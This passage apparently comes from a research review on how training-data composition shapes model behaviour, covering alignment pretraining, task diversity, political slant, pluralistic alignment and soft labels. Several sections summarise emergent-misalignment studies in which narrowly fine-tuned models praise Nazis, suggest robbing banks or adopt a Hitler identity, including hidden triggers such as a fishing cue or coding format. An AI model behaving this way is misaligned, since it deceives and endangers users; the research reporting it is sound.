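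*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the number of synthetic documents about AI systems that behave badly or well. Adding documents about bad behaviour made the models behave badly more often, while adding documents about good behaviour cut the rate of misaligned behaviour (conduct that conflicts with what developers intend) from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

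This counts against the hope that models will learn from bad examples what to avoid. Andreas's account, in which language models infer who is writing and continue as that writer would, explains it fairly well. A model that has to write as an AI system will draw on its corpus's descriptions of how AI systems behave. *Alignment Pretraining* addressed the problem by adding good examples to an ordinary corpus, apparently without needing to filter the rest, and this had only a marginal effect on general ability.

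### When exposure helps

O'Brien and colleagues offer a speculative way to reconcile their results with those of the other two filtering studies. They distinguish precise knowledge, such as facts from a specialised branch of science, from propensities, such as a tendency to be abusive or to go along with harmful requests. They suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so deleting those documents removes it. A propensity, they suggest, doesn't depend on any particular set of facts, and a model may need to understand the bad behaviour to resist it.

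The distinction explains why deletion worked for biology, but it makes exposure sound more helpful than it was. Misaligned behaviour is a propensity, and training on text about it made models behave worse. Training on 4chan made models more abusive until somebody corrected them. Wherever exposure did help, the model or its operators had another way to identify the bad text. Longpre and colleagues supplied labelled examples in fine-tuning, Li and colleagues supplied steering directions and preference pairs, and Maini and colleagues gave all their models safety training.

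So a moderate amount of raw toxic text is worth keeping if developers want a model to detect toxicity, or if they will later train or steer it away from toxicity. If people will use the model without that later training or steering, a toxicity filter is better because it roughly halved toxic writing. Training on text that explains or flags the harm worked best for keeping models from complying with harmful requests, although no experiment has separated the effects of flags and explanations. When developers wanted a model not to know something, deleting text about it worked best.

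The essay recommends the exposure without the correcting signal. That signal is easy to produce for toxicity, because a person or a classifier can usually recognise an insult from the words alone. But nobody can reliably label a budget figure as false just by reading the sentence that contains it, so a developer who wanted to teach source judgement the same way would first have to check the facts.

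## Narrow and varied training sets compared

Developers can't check every fact in a corpus, so it would help if variety alone made models more discerning. Far more experiments have varied the tasks or skill levels in training data than the viewpoints. Models trained on many different tasks can solve new ones, and a chess model trained on games by many different players can outplay them all.

### How many tasks a model needs

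Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, asked how many tasks a network must meet in training before it can work out a new one from examples in its prompt. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The prompt contained up to 16 examples, each with an input x, also eight numbers, and an output

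y = w · x + noise.

This is like working out a shop's prices from other people's baskets and roughly remembered bills. The network is given the baskets and bills but not the prices, and has to predict the next bill.

The researchers drew a fixed number of hidden lists and built all the training text from them. A network can memorise these lists, check which ones fit the examples in the prompt, and average those. Or it can estimate the list from the examples alone using ridge regression, which also works on lists that were not in the training data. Memorising gives the lower training loss because every training task uses one of the memorised lists.

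When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the networks behaved as if they had memorised them and did badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, they moved towards the general method, and with 32,768 tasks they solved new ones about as well as ridge regression does. Training on more examples of the same tasks moved the networks away from the general method when there were fewer than about 16,000 tasks, and closer to it when there were more than about 33,000. These thresholds depended on the network and the task. For a smaller network, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and it roughly doubled each time the hidden list doubled in length.

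This corpus contains disagreement only in the sense that two tasks give different outputs for the same input. Each output is right for its own task, and all the examples in a prompt come from one task, so the network never has to choose between conflicting answers. The result is therefore evidence only for training on varied tasks.

One guess, based on the results of Raventós and colleagues, is that a model trained on a few dozen newspapers might memorise their reputations, while one trained on many thousands might learn a general way to estimate an unfamiliar newspaper's reliability. The researchers tested nothing like this, and they point out that it is unclear how to divide ordinary text into tasks and count them.

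### What rare tasks add

The number of tasks matters, and so does how unusual they are. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, trained networks on similar regression problems and drew the hidden lists from distributions with the same centre and variance but different tails. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme tasks more often. Azizian and Hasan then tested the networks on tasks at increasing distances from the centre.

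When the supply of training tasks was unlimited, light tails were better for test tasks near the centre and heavy tails were better for distant ones. Their theory explains why. For an ideal learner that has seen T examples in its prompt, the main term in the bound on its error in identifying the task is proportional to

(1/T) · log(1/π(θ*)),

where π(θ*) is how densely the training distribution covers the true task θ*. With a normal distribution, the logarithm grows with the square of the task's distance from the centre. With a heavy-tailed one, it grows only with the logarithm of that distance. Moving a task from 10 units away to 100 therefore multiplies the term by about 100 in the normal case and only doubles it in the heavy-tailed case.

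Heavy tails also have a drawback, because a small sample from a heavy-tailed distribution represents the whole distribution poorly. With few training tasks, the theory predicts worse generalisation, and in the experiments the heavy-tailed networks lost their advantage on distant tasks.

Azizian and Hasan tested only numerical tasks, but they suggest that text may involve the same trade-off. If it does, a developer has more reason to keep some unusual pages in a very large corpus than in a small one. The argument depends on how rare a page is, not on whether it disagrees with other pages, so it applies equally to a page about orchid diseases and a page of conspiracy theories.

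### Chess players who make different mistakes

Disagreement matters more directly in *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which examines when a model can outperform the people it imitates. Suppose that in some position, players find the best move 40% of the time and choose each of six worse moves 10% of the time. A model that reproduces these frequencies also finds the best move 40% of the time, but one that always plays its most probable move finds it every time.

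Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable output. At a temperature of 1, the model samples in proportion to its probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely option. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if every expert is equally likely to supply each training example, a model that perfectly matches the data can't beat the best expert at a temperature of 1. At low temperature, the model in effect takes a majority vote and can beat all of them. The vote can also combine different strengths. If one chess player knows openings and another knows endgames, and each plays randomly elsewhere, the good moves get the most votes because the random votes are divided among many moves.

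Researchers trained networks with 50 million parameters to predict the text of human chess games, drawn from about a billion games on the website Lichess. Each network learned only from players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks saw the moves and the result of each game, but not the ratings or the rules of chess. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players below 1000 and below 1300 played at a level of about 1500. The network trained on players below 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from.

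Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. By a chess engine's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the average chance of winning for the weakest group's network from 37.8% to 40.0%, but in some positions the chance rose by more than five points. This fits the idea that a weak player can play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

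To explain the failure at 1500, Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions. Variety fell as the rating limit rose, so the stronger players made fewer scattered errors that a vote could cancel. This explanation is plausible, but the three datasets also differ in skill, and the same pattern would appear if a network of this size couldn't play much above 1500. Zhang and colleagues found better support in a toy classification problem where they controlled the variety directly. Five artificial experts applied noisy versions of the correct rule, and the trained model beat the best of them when the experts differed widely and the temperature was low.

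Contrast helped these models only because the errors were scattered, as in Krestnikov's experiments. If 60% of players make the same mistake, the majority vote will be wrong too. The network can improve without identifying which players are reliable.

Low temperature improves the chess by discarding less common moves, but it would also discard minority opinions, which does harm when a model should represent several viewpoints. If 60% of a town's letters oppose closing the main street to cars and 40% support it, a model trained on those letters that always writes the most probable opinion will oppose the closure every time.

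### Bad answers that spread

Narrow training can also damage abilities that a model already has. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, a result researchers call emergent misalignment.

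*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls in the original experiment. One answered the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned, which suggests that misalignment depends on what an answer implies about whoever gives it.

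*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the same spread from training in eight other domains, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each domain, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Models fine-tuned on either kind of wrong answer became misaligned, as measured on 44 test questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

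Datasets of correct answers were equally narrow but caused no misalignment, so narrowness alone does not explain emergent misalignment. The effect is therefore weak evidence that models need variety. It better supports the case for selection, since models became misaligned after training on 6,000 wrong answers about cars but not after training on 6,000 correct ones.

Wang and colleagues then compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They found a feature that becomes active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. They propose that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that training on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them. This explanation is similar to Andreas's account of how models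 infer an author.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced the features responsible for emergent misalignment in four open models to web documents about villainous characters and domination. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. Training on text about villains therefore seems much safer than training on a villain's answers. This gives some support for keeping unpleasant text in pretraining data, although the stories about misbehaving AI systems in *Alignment Pretraining* did make models behave worse.

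The explanation is not settled. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes several competing accounts, each supported by different models and data, and cites evidence that measured rates of misalignment change substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold. The damage is also uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use the model's activations from before the narrow fine-tuning to predict which questions would later get misaligned answers. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), behaviour spread more widely when its training context had first been brought close to the model's default character.

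A character can spread beyond the training examples even when the answers are neither false nor harmful. A later dataset by Betley and colleagues contains 90 innocuous answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, among 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions ask for the same unusual answer format. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on this data and asked for its name in that format, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. The model had combined scattered facts into an identity that no single example stated, but it used this inference about the supposed author to imitate him rather than to assess what he said.

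### Partisan answers

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, looked for the same kind of spread in the political opinions that models express. They started from Pew Research Center survey questions and had GPT-4 generate roughly 6,000 more on six topics: crime and guns, the economy, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. GPT-4 also wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question, without naming any party or ideology.

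They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers that shared one political leaning and one topic, and tested the models on all six topics. To keep the topics separate, they removed training questions that also touched on another topic. GPT-4 classified each answer as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1), so a model's average could shift by at most 2 points.

Both models shifted in the direction of their training, and the shift carried over to most other topics. GPT-3.5 trained on right-leaning answers about race gave strongly right-leaning answers about science. Some rightward shifts came close to the maximum of 2, partly because the models started out left-leaning on most topics and had further to move. GPT-3.5 shifted more than Llama 2. As few as 100 partisan examples shifted a model across topics, and the effect persisted when partisan examples made up only 2% of the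 training data.

GPT-4 both wrote the answers and graded the models, which could exaggerate the shift if it recognised its own partisan phrasing. Chen and colleagues checked its classifications against those of three human annotators and two other models and found high agreement.

This experiment does concern viewpoints, and it shows how easily one-sided fine-tuning changes the opinions a model gives by default. It doesn't show that the model lost the ability to argue the other side, because the test measured only what it wrote without being asked to do so. A model that now argues for looser gun laws might still write an excellent case for stricter ones when asked. Andreas's account would predict both the new default and the retained ability, because fine-tuning changes which writer the model imitates, while its knowledge of other writers comes from pretraining.

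### A political slant from training on facts

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether training on plain facts, rather than partisan answers, can shift a model's politics. They studied reward models, which score answers so that developers can train another model to produce higher-scoring ones. They trained Pythia models of three sizes, up to 6.9 billion parameters, to prefer true statements to false ones. The four datasets covered scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and simple facts that other models had generated.

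The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. The left-leaning statements received higher average scores in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset. The gap usually grew with model size. It also varied by topic, with left-leaning statements doing best on labour unions and right-leaning ones doing better on taxation and the death penalty.

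Political content in the training data doesn't explain the slant, because the researchers removed examples that touched on politics before training. These made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. The researchers also checked whether false statements and right-leaning statements share wording patterns, such as more negation, by training a very simple model that uses only three-word sequences. It showed a similar slant on the generated facts but not on the other three datasets.

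The February essay warns that a curated corpus reflects its curators' worldview, and here a slant appeared even though the curators had chosen uncontroversial facts. But the source of the slant is unknown. The Pythia models were pretrained on a broad range of text and may have learned the association then, in which case exposure to many viewpoints didn't prevent it. Fulay and colleagues also leave open whether training for truth produces more slant than training for any other goal. And some political statements rest on factual claims, so a preference for one side on an issue such as climate change may partly reflect accuracy.

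### Does mixing in good examples help?

One possible remedy for a narrow dataset is to add ordinary or contrary examples. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and replaced some of the wrong answers with right ones from the same domain. With health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were subtly wrong, so a majority of right answers did not always prevent it in these tests. With code, misalignment appeared only once 75% of the answers were wrong. The toxic-persona feature was already more active when 5% of the examples were bad, before any misaligned answers appeared.

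Dubiński and colleagues found that a mixed dataset can cause a more serious problem by teaching a model when to misbehave. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when they changed the prompt "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" to mention a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned.

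In other experiments, the researchers used training sets that mixed insecure code with helpful conversations on unrelated subjects. They asked the same test questions with and without an instruction to answer as Python text, a format that resembles the coding data. The table shows GPT-4o's rates of misaligned answers.

| Training data | Ordinary questions | With the coding format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversation | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
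| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful conversation | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| All insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | near zero | 0.41% |

Adding 10% helpful conversation nearly eliminated misalignment on ordinary questions, but cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% barely reduced it when the prompt contained the coding cue. Even a mixture with 5% insecure code left some misalignment. Training on good examples afterwards worked far better than mixing them in. Wang and colleagues also found that 35 training steps, with four examples of secure code in each, reduced misalignment on their test to 0.1%, and the same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. However, they tested without a coding cue.

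Other results suggest that the benefit of mixing depends on the data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that adding unrelated conversations to bad financial, medical or sports advice reduced misalignment only slightly, if at all, and that the choice of subject had a much larger effect. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that two common ways of restraining fine-tuning reduce the spread of a trait mainly because the model learns the trait less well.

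Explaining the bad examples also doesn't always prevent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues retested the control in which users ask for insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question came with a similar classroom explanation. For GPT-4o, that rate was only 0.3%. They also tried inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that explains the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This suppressed misalignment on ordinary questions, but harmless instructions could bring it back, including one that described the model as "a maximally truth-seeking AI".

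These mixtures did teach the models to make distinctions. The recipe model separated fish from everything else, much as a model trained on labelled sources can separate Fact Monster from 4chan. But it learned to use the distinction to choose which answers to produce, not to identify unreliable ones.

Whether opposing opinions would limit the spread of partisan ones is a different question, because the aim is to keep both sides available rather than suppress one. Chen and colleagues' dataset is well suited to testing this because it pairs every question with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. A researcher could train one model on both answers, another on the same number of answers from one side, and a third on neutral answers, then ask each model to state an opinion, argue for either side, and describe what the two sides disagree about.

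## Training models to represent several viewpoints

A model can represent a dispute in more than one way, and training for one way can work against another. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims. Suppose people ask a model whether their town should close its main street to cars, and a survey found that 60% of residents oppose the closure and 40% support it.

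- **Overton pluralism** means presenting the range of reasonable answers. The model would set out the shopkeeper's case, the cyclist's case and perhaps a compromise such as closing the street at weekends. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society finds acceptable at a given time.
- **Steerable pluralism** means adopting a viewpoint on request. Asked to answer as the shopkeeper would, the model would argue against the closure in terms the shopkeeper recognises.
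- **Distributional pluralism** means matching the spread of opinion in a population. If 100 people asked the question, about 60 would get an answer opposing the closure and 40 an answer supporting it.

A model that always lists both cases fails the distributional test, while a model whose answers match the survey gives each user only one side. The Overton answer can also mislead by presenting a fringe view as if it had as much support as a popular one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, which was difficult for models at the time.

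The Overton window is no guide to truth either. In Wilson's cigarette example, a warning against smoking might have fallen outside the window.

### Why post-training narrows the answers

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Lake and colleagues to support the claim that base models, which have only been pretrained, partly match the opinions in their pretraining data. We would expect this if models learn to infer who is writing. Learning from human preferences then tends to narrow the spread of opinions. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) offer a mathematical explanation in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*.

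In this kind of post-training, raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score answers from their choices. If a share p of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting scores differ by log(p/(1 − p)). The language model then learns to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the model before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far π's answers have moved from π₀'s, and β sets how heavily the training penalises that movement. The best solution has the odds

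π(A)/π(B) = [π₀(A)/π₀(B)] · [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β).

Developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the formula raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer A, β is 0.1 and the model starts with no preference, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, and the model gives A 99.9999% of the time. With the town's 60–40 split, it would oppose the closure 98.3% of the time. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same best solution, but doesn't use a separate reward model.

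This matters for the February essay because pretraining enters the formula only through the starting odds, which are not raised to a power. If pretraining had left the model favouring the closure by four to one, the model would still end up opposing it about 93.5% of the time. A developer could therefore include plenty of contrasting material in pretraining and see almost none of it in the default answers. The minority view may remain in the weights, where a prompt can still bring it out, as probably happens after partisan fine-tuning.

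The formula describes the end point of ideal training, and real training may stop short of it. The value p is the share of raters who prefer an answer, which can differ from the share who hold the opinion. If most raters prefer an answer that sets out both sides, then under the same formula the model gives that answer almost every time. Sorensen and colleagues note that preference training could push models towards Overton pluralism, to the extent that users prefer it.

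Slocum and colleagues fix the problem by splitting the penalty in two. The KL divergence equals H(π, π₀) − H(π). The entropy H(π) measures how varied the new model's answers are, and the cross-entropy H(π, π₀) measures how unlikely the old model would have found them. Standard training gives both the same weight, β. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight, α, and maximises

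average reward + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π₀).

The raters' odds are now raised to the power 1/α, and the starting odds to the power β/α. When α is 1, a 60–40 split among raters stays close to 60–40 in the model's answers.

Raising the temperature also adds variety, but it flattens the probabilities for each token separately, so small errors accumulate. When asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor, a DPO-trained model kept naming her Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, its output varied more but included fragments of computer code. Soft Preference Learning in effect applies the temperature to whole answers, which keeps the sentences mostly intact.

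The researchers trained Mistral-7B with Soft Preference Learning and with DPO, then measured the variety and quality of 16 sampled answers to each of 500 prompts. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine combinations of measures. On six of the nine, it also beat every other sampling method they tried.

They also had the models respond 32 times to each of 60 political statements, and another model rated how strongly each response agreed. The new method, with α at twice β, produced a wider spread of opinions than standard DPO, but no one compared that spread with the opinions of a real population. At that setting, with β at 0.1, the formula would still turn an 80–20 split into 99.9 to 0.1, so the model was far from proportional representation.

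The researchers recommend a middle setting for α because quality fell as α approached 1. One possible reason is that preserving disagreement also preserves rating errors, which the method does not distinguish from minority opinions. Raters disagree on about 37% of the comparisons in one of the training sets, and much of that disagreement is probably random error.

A similar trade-off appeared on hard school mathematics problems. With 128 attempts allowed, the more varied model solved 58.3% and the DPO model 48.8%. With a single attempt, the varied model did slightly worse, at 1.2% against 1.4%. Its variety helped only when a checker could pick out a correct attempt, and the main street example has no such checker.

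### Rewarding a wider range of answers

A more direct approach is to reward a model for covering many perspectives. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, built a dataset of 30,781 prompts, each describing a social situation and paired with at least five distinct perspectives. They started from an existing collection, ValuePrism, and removed perspectives that repeated others. More than half of the situations had at least one repeat. Where only three or four perspectives remained, they used the model Qwen3-14B to write more, for a total of five.

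Training began with 16,000 example answers, also by Qwen3-14B, that listed perspectives and then summarised them. Reinforcement learning followed on 12,000 prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote several answers, and training strengthened those that scored above the group's average. The reward had three parts:

- Coverage, worth up to 1.5, is the share of the reference perspectives that the answer includes. A small model trained to judge similarity pairs each perspective in the answer with at most one reference.
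- Uniqueness, worth up to 0.3, is the share of the answer's perspectives that don't repeat another.
- Format, worth up to 0.2, is for laying out the answer as instructed.

Suppose an answer lists five distinct perspectives, three of which match the five references. Coverage of 60% earns 1.2, and full marks for uniqueness and format bring the total to 1.7 out of 2. Without the uniqueness reward, the model raised its coverage by writing longer and longer answers. The rule that each reference can match only one of the answer's perspectives mattered more. Without it, the score of a 3-billion-parameter model on prompts with five references fell from 54.6 to 39.4.

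The table compares the trained models with models that were only instructed to give several perspectives. On the home test, which uses held-out prompts from the same dataset, a classifier estimates how strongly the answer implies each reference perspective (0 to 100). OP-Bench has 60 questions with opinions that real users wrote, and another model judges how well each answer represents those opinions (0 to 1).

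| Model | Home test | OP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, instructed | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Llama3.2-3B, instructed | 21.2 | 0.394 |
| Llama3.2-3B, trained | 45.6 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-8B, instructed | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, instructed | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, instructed | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training raised the Qwen models' scores by more than 70% on the paper's own test, but by only 10% and 27% on OP-Bench. All three trained models beat GPT-5.4, a much larger model, on the paper's own test, but GPT-5.4 scored higher than they did on real users' opinions when given only an instruction.

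The difference is probably due largely to who wrote the reference perspectives. Fu and colleagues call them "human reference perspectives", but a ChatGPT model wrote the first versions and people then reviewed them. A reviewer can reject a perspective that makes no sense, but may not notice that a whole group's view is missing. The researchers acknowledge that the data may favour the values of majority groups. A model that scores well on the home test has therefore learned, at least partly, to reproduce a ChatGPT model's version of human views.

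The OP-Bench gains still show better coverage, but they are little evidence of better judgement, because the reward doesn't depend on whether an argument is sound. An answer that gave the shopkeeper and the cyclist conflicting traffic counts could earn full marks. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.4 rated answers on five qualities, including factuality, and gave the trained Qwen3-8B an average of 4.73 out of 5 and its own answers 4.58. Because these scores average all five qualities, greater clarity or engagement could offset lower accuracy.

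### Matching what groups believe

Surveys avoid the problem of model-written opinions because real people answer them. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) introduces SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 questions and about 70,000 records of how groups of Americans answered them. Each group shares a trait such as region, income or ideology.

They fine-tuned models on 3,229 of the questions, all from the Pew Research Center. The prompt names a group and asks a question, and the model assigns a probability to each possible answer. Training minimises

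KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) · log[p(a)/q(a)],

where p(a) is the share of the group that chose answer a and q(a) is the model's probability for it. This loss is severe on a model that neglects a common answer. If a group splits 60–40 on closing the main street, a model that predicts 60–40 has a loss of zero, while one that predicts 98.3 to 1.7 has a loss of about 0.97. Preference training rewards a model for backing the winner, whereas this loss penalises it for forgetting the losers.

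The researchers tested the models on other Pew surveys, which included topics absent from the training data, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The score is the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and actual distributions of answers, where 0 is a perfect match. It measures how far the model's probabilities would have to shift along the answer scale, so mistaking "somewhat likely" for "very likely" adds less to the score than mistaking it for "very unlikely". The table gives the best result from prompting alone and the result after fine-tuning.

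| Model | Pew, prompted | Pew, fine-tuned | General Social Survey, prompted | General Social Survey, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

A baseline that gives every answer the same probability scores 0.178 on the Pew questions and 0.208 on the General Social Survey. The smallest model barely beat this baseline when it was only prompted. A fresh sample of the same respondents would score about 0.03, and the fine-tuned models remain far from that limit. For Llama-3-70B, fine-tuning closed about 40% of the distance to it on the Pew questions and half on the General Social Survey.

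Suh and colleagues report that the improvement also extends to groups absent from the training data. This is the best evidence in this area that training can make models more accurate about what people believe, because the tests use real answers to new questions. It also casts some doubt on the idea that a broad corpus is enough. These models had already been trained on a large amount of web text, yet they predicted group opinion poorly until they were trained on measurements of it. The researchers note that web text rarely links an opinion to the group that holds it and represents some groups far more than others. Earlier studies they cite found that prompted models resemble wealthy and educated Americans and give stereotyped answers for less represented groups.

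Predicting a group's answers doesn't require understanding its reasons. The model outputs probabilities for lettered options, and could learn that a group tends to choose option B without being able to write an argument for it that the group's members would endorse. Similarly, *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of decisions in organisations, found that in one domain models made about equally accurate decisions but differed widely in how well their decision process matched the organisation's.

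A system's coverage of viewpoints can differ greatly from its accuracy about groups. Modular Pluralism fine-tunes several small models, each on text from a different community, and has another model combine their outputs. The essay recommends something similar, but without a separate model for each community. On Fu and colleagues' own test, Modular Pluralism scored 39.2, level with GPT-5.4. When Suh and colleagues used it to predict survey answers, its distance from the actual answers on the Pew questions was 0.285, much worse than giving every answer the same probability.

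The two teams set up the system differently, so the comparison is rough. But the result makes sense, because text from six communities can supply six points of view without any information about how many people hold each.

### Keeping disagreement in the labels

Contrasting views also appear in datasets for classifiers, where several people label the same text and developers usually keep only the majority label. If two annotators call a post hateful and one doesn't, the usual label is "hateful". Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives in Play*, kept the disagreement by using "soft labels", which turn the votes into probabilities so that the dissenting vote still counts in training.

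They fine-tuned two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to detect hate speech, abuse and irony, and to identify an article's stance on a controversial topic. They compared training on soft labels with training on majority labels and with an ensemble that learned each annotator's labels separately and then took a vote. They measured performance with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives rare and common categories equal weight.

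| Task and model | Majority label | Ensemble | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, RoBERTa | 48.6 | 47.8 | 72.3 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 47.8 | 47.8 | 71.0 |
| Abuse, RoBERTa | 61.2 | 45.1 | 49.0 |
| Abuse, BERT | 45.1 | 45.1 | 57.7 |
| Irony, RoBERTa | 66.8 | 59.9 | 69.4 |
| Irony, BERT | 56.8 | 48.0 | 61.0 |
| Stance, RoBERTa | 45.6 | 59.2 | 61.1 |
| Stance, BERT | 39.2 | 43.3 | 45.2 |

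The large gains on hate speech are over baselines that had failed to learn the task. About 91.5% of the test posts aren't hateful, and a classifier that always answers "not hateful" gets a macro-F1 of 47.8, exactly the score of BERT with majority labels. The BERT baselines for abuse also match the score for always answering "not abusive". Soft labels may have helped these classifiers stop giving the same answer every time, but better settings might have done the same with majority labels. Where the baselines did learn something, soft labels beat the better baseline by two to four points on irony and stance, but lost to it by 12 points on abuse.

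Soft labels also brought the models' probabilities closer to the annotators' votes on all four tasks. This is less surprising, since only the soft-label models were trained to match those votes.

To keep the comparison fair, Muscato and colleagues left out texts with no majority label, which removed some of the most contested cases. Most texts in three of the four datasets had only about three annotators, so a 2–1 split is weak evidence about a wider population. Soft labels also don't record who disagreed or why, so a classifier trained on them may learn that a joke divides people but cannot explain the division.

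### Telling perspectives apart

To represent viewpoints well, a model has to recognise when two differently worded arguments make the same point. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 762 opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, a debate site that sorts arguments into pro and con. GPT-4o expanded each opinion into five versions of about 100 words, using details and style from Reddit comments.

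The benchmark has three tasks, each with 500 examples. In the counting task, the model counts the distinct opinions in a mixture of arguments. In the matching task, it identifies the original opinion that an argument was expanded from. In the polarity task, it determines whether most of the arguments in a mixture are for or against. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and how often the opinion chosen in the matching task was at least on the correct side of the debate.

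| | Counting | Matching | Right side | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 44.0 | 90.6 | 94.3 | 85.6 |
| GPT-4o | 29.2 | 74.8 | 81.2 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.2 | 72.2 | 80.4 | 55.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 36.2 | 72.0 | 80.2 | 66.4 |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 31.2 | 85.4 | 95.0 | 67.2 |

Some models did better than people on some measures, although Nie and colleagues say that people clearly beat every model. The last model in the table chose the right side slightly more often than people did. In the counting task, people's answers were off by 1.01 on average, while GPT-4o-mini's were off by 0.94. People got the exact count right less than half the time, so the boundaries between opinions may be less clear than the answer key implies.

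On the 47 counting examples that all 12 models got wrong, 71.5% of the wrong answers were too high, because the models counted reworded opinions as new ones. A model that does this could fill an answer with five versions of the shopkeeper's complaint and present them as five perspectives. The uniqueness reward is meant to prevent this.

In the polarity task, concessions caused most of the errors that every model made. A writer might begin an argument for legalising cannabis by admitting the health risks, and the models would classify the argument as opposed. Of the 34 examples they all got wrong, 20 had this structure. This is a serious weakness in a model meant to represent viewpoints fairly, because careful writers often begin by granting the other side a point.

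The last two models in the table are versions of Qwen2.5-32B with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, so comparing them with the original roughly shows the effect of that training. Both scored 11 or 12 points higher than Qwen2.5-32B on polarity, but only one improved at matching, and neither clearly improved at counting. Reasoning training may therefore help a model follow an argument through to its conclusion, even without training aimed at viewpoints. However, the two models learned from different data and by different methods, and all the models tested are now old.

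Another limitation is that GPT-4o helped write the arguments by expanding opinions from Kialo. Human reviewers rated a sample of 100 expansions 4.92 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original opinions, so the expansions probably don't distort what people said. The style may be less human, since some reviewers noticed machine-like phrasing. None of the three tasks tests whether a model can tell which argument has better evidence, so a model could get a perfect score and still give a false traffic count as much weight as a true one.

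## One-sided news in training data and in model answers

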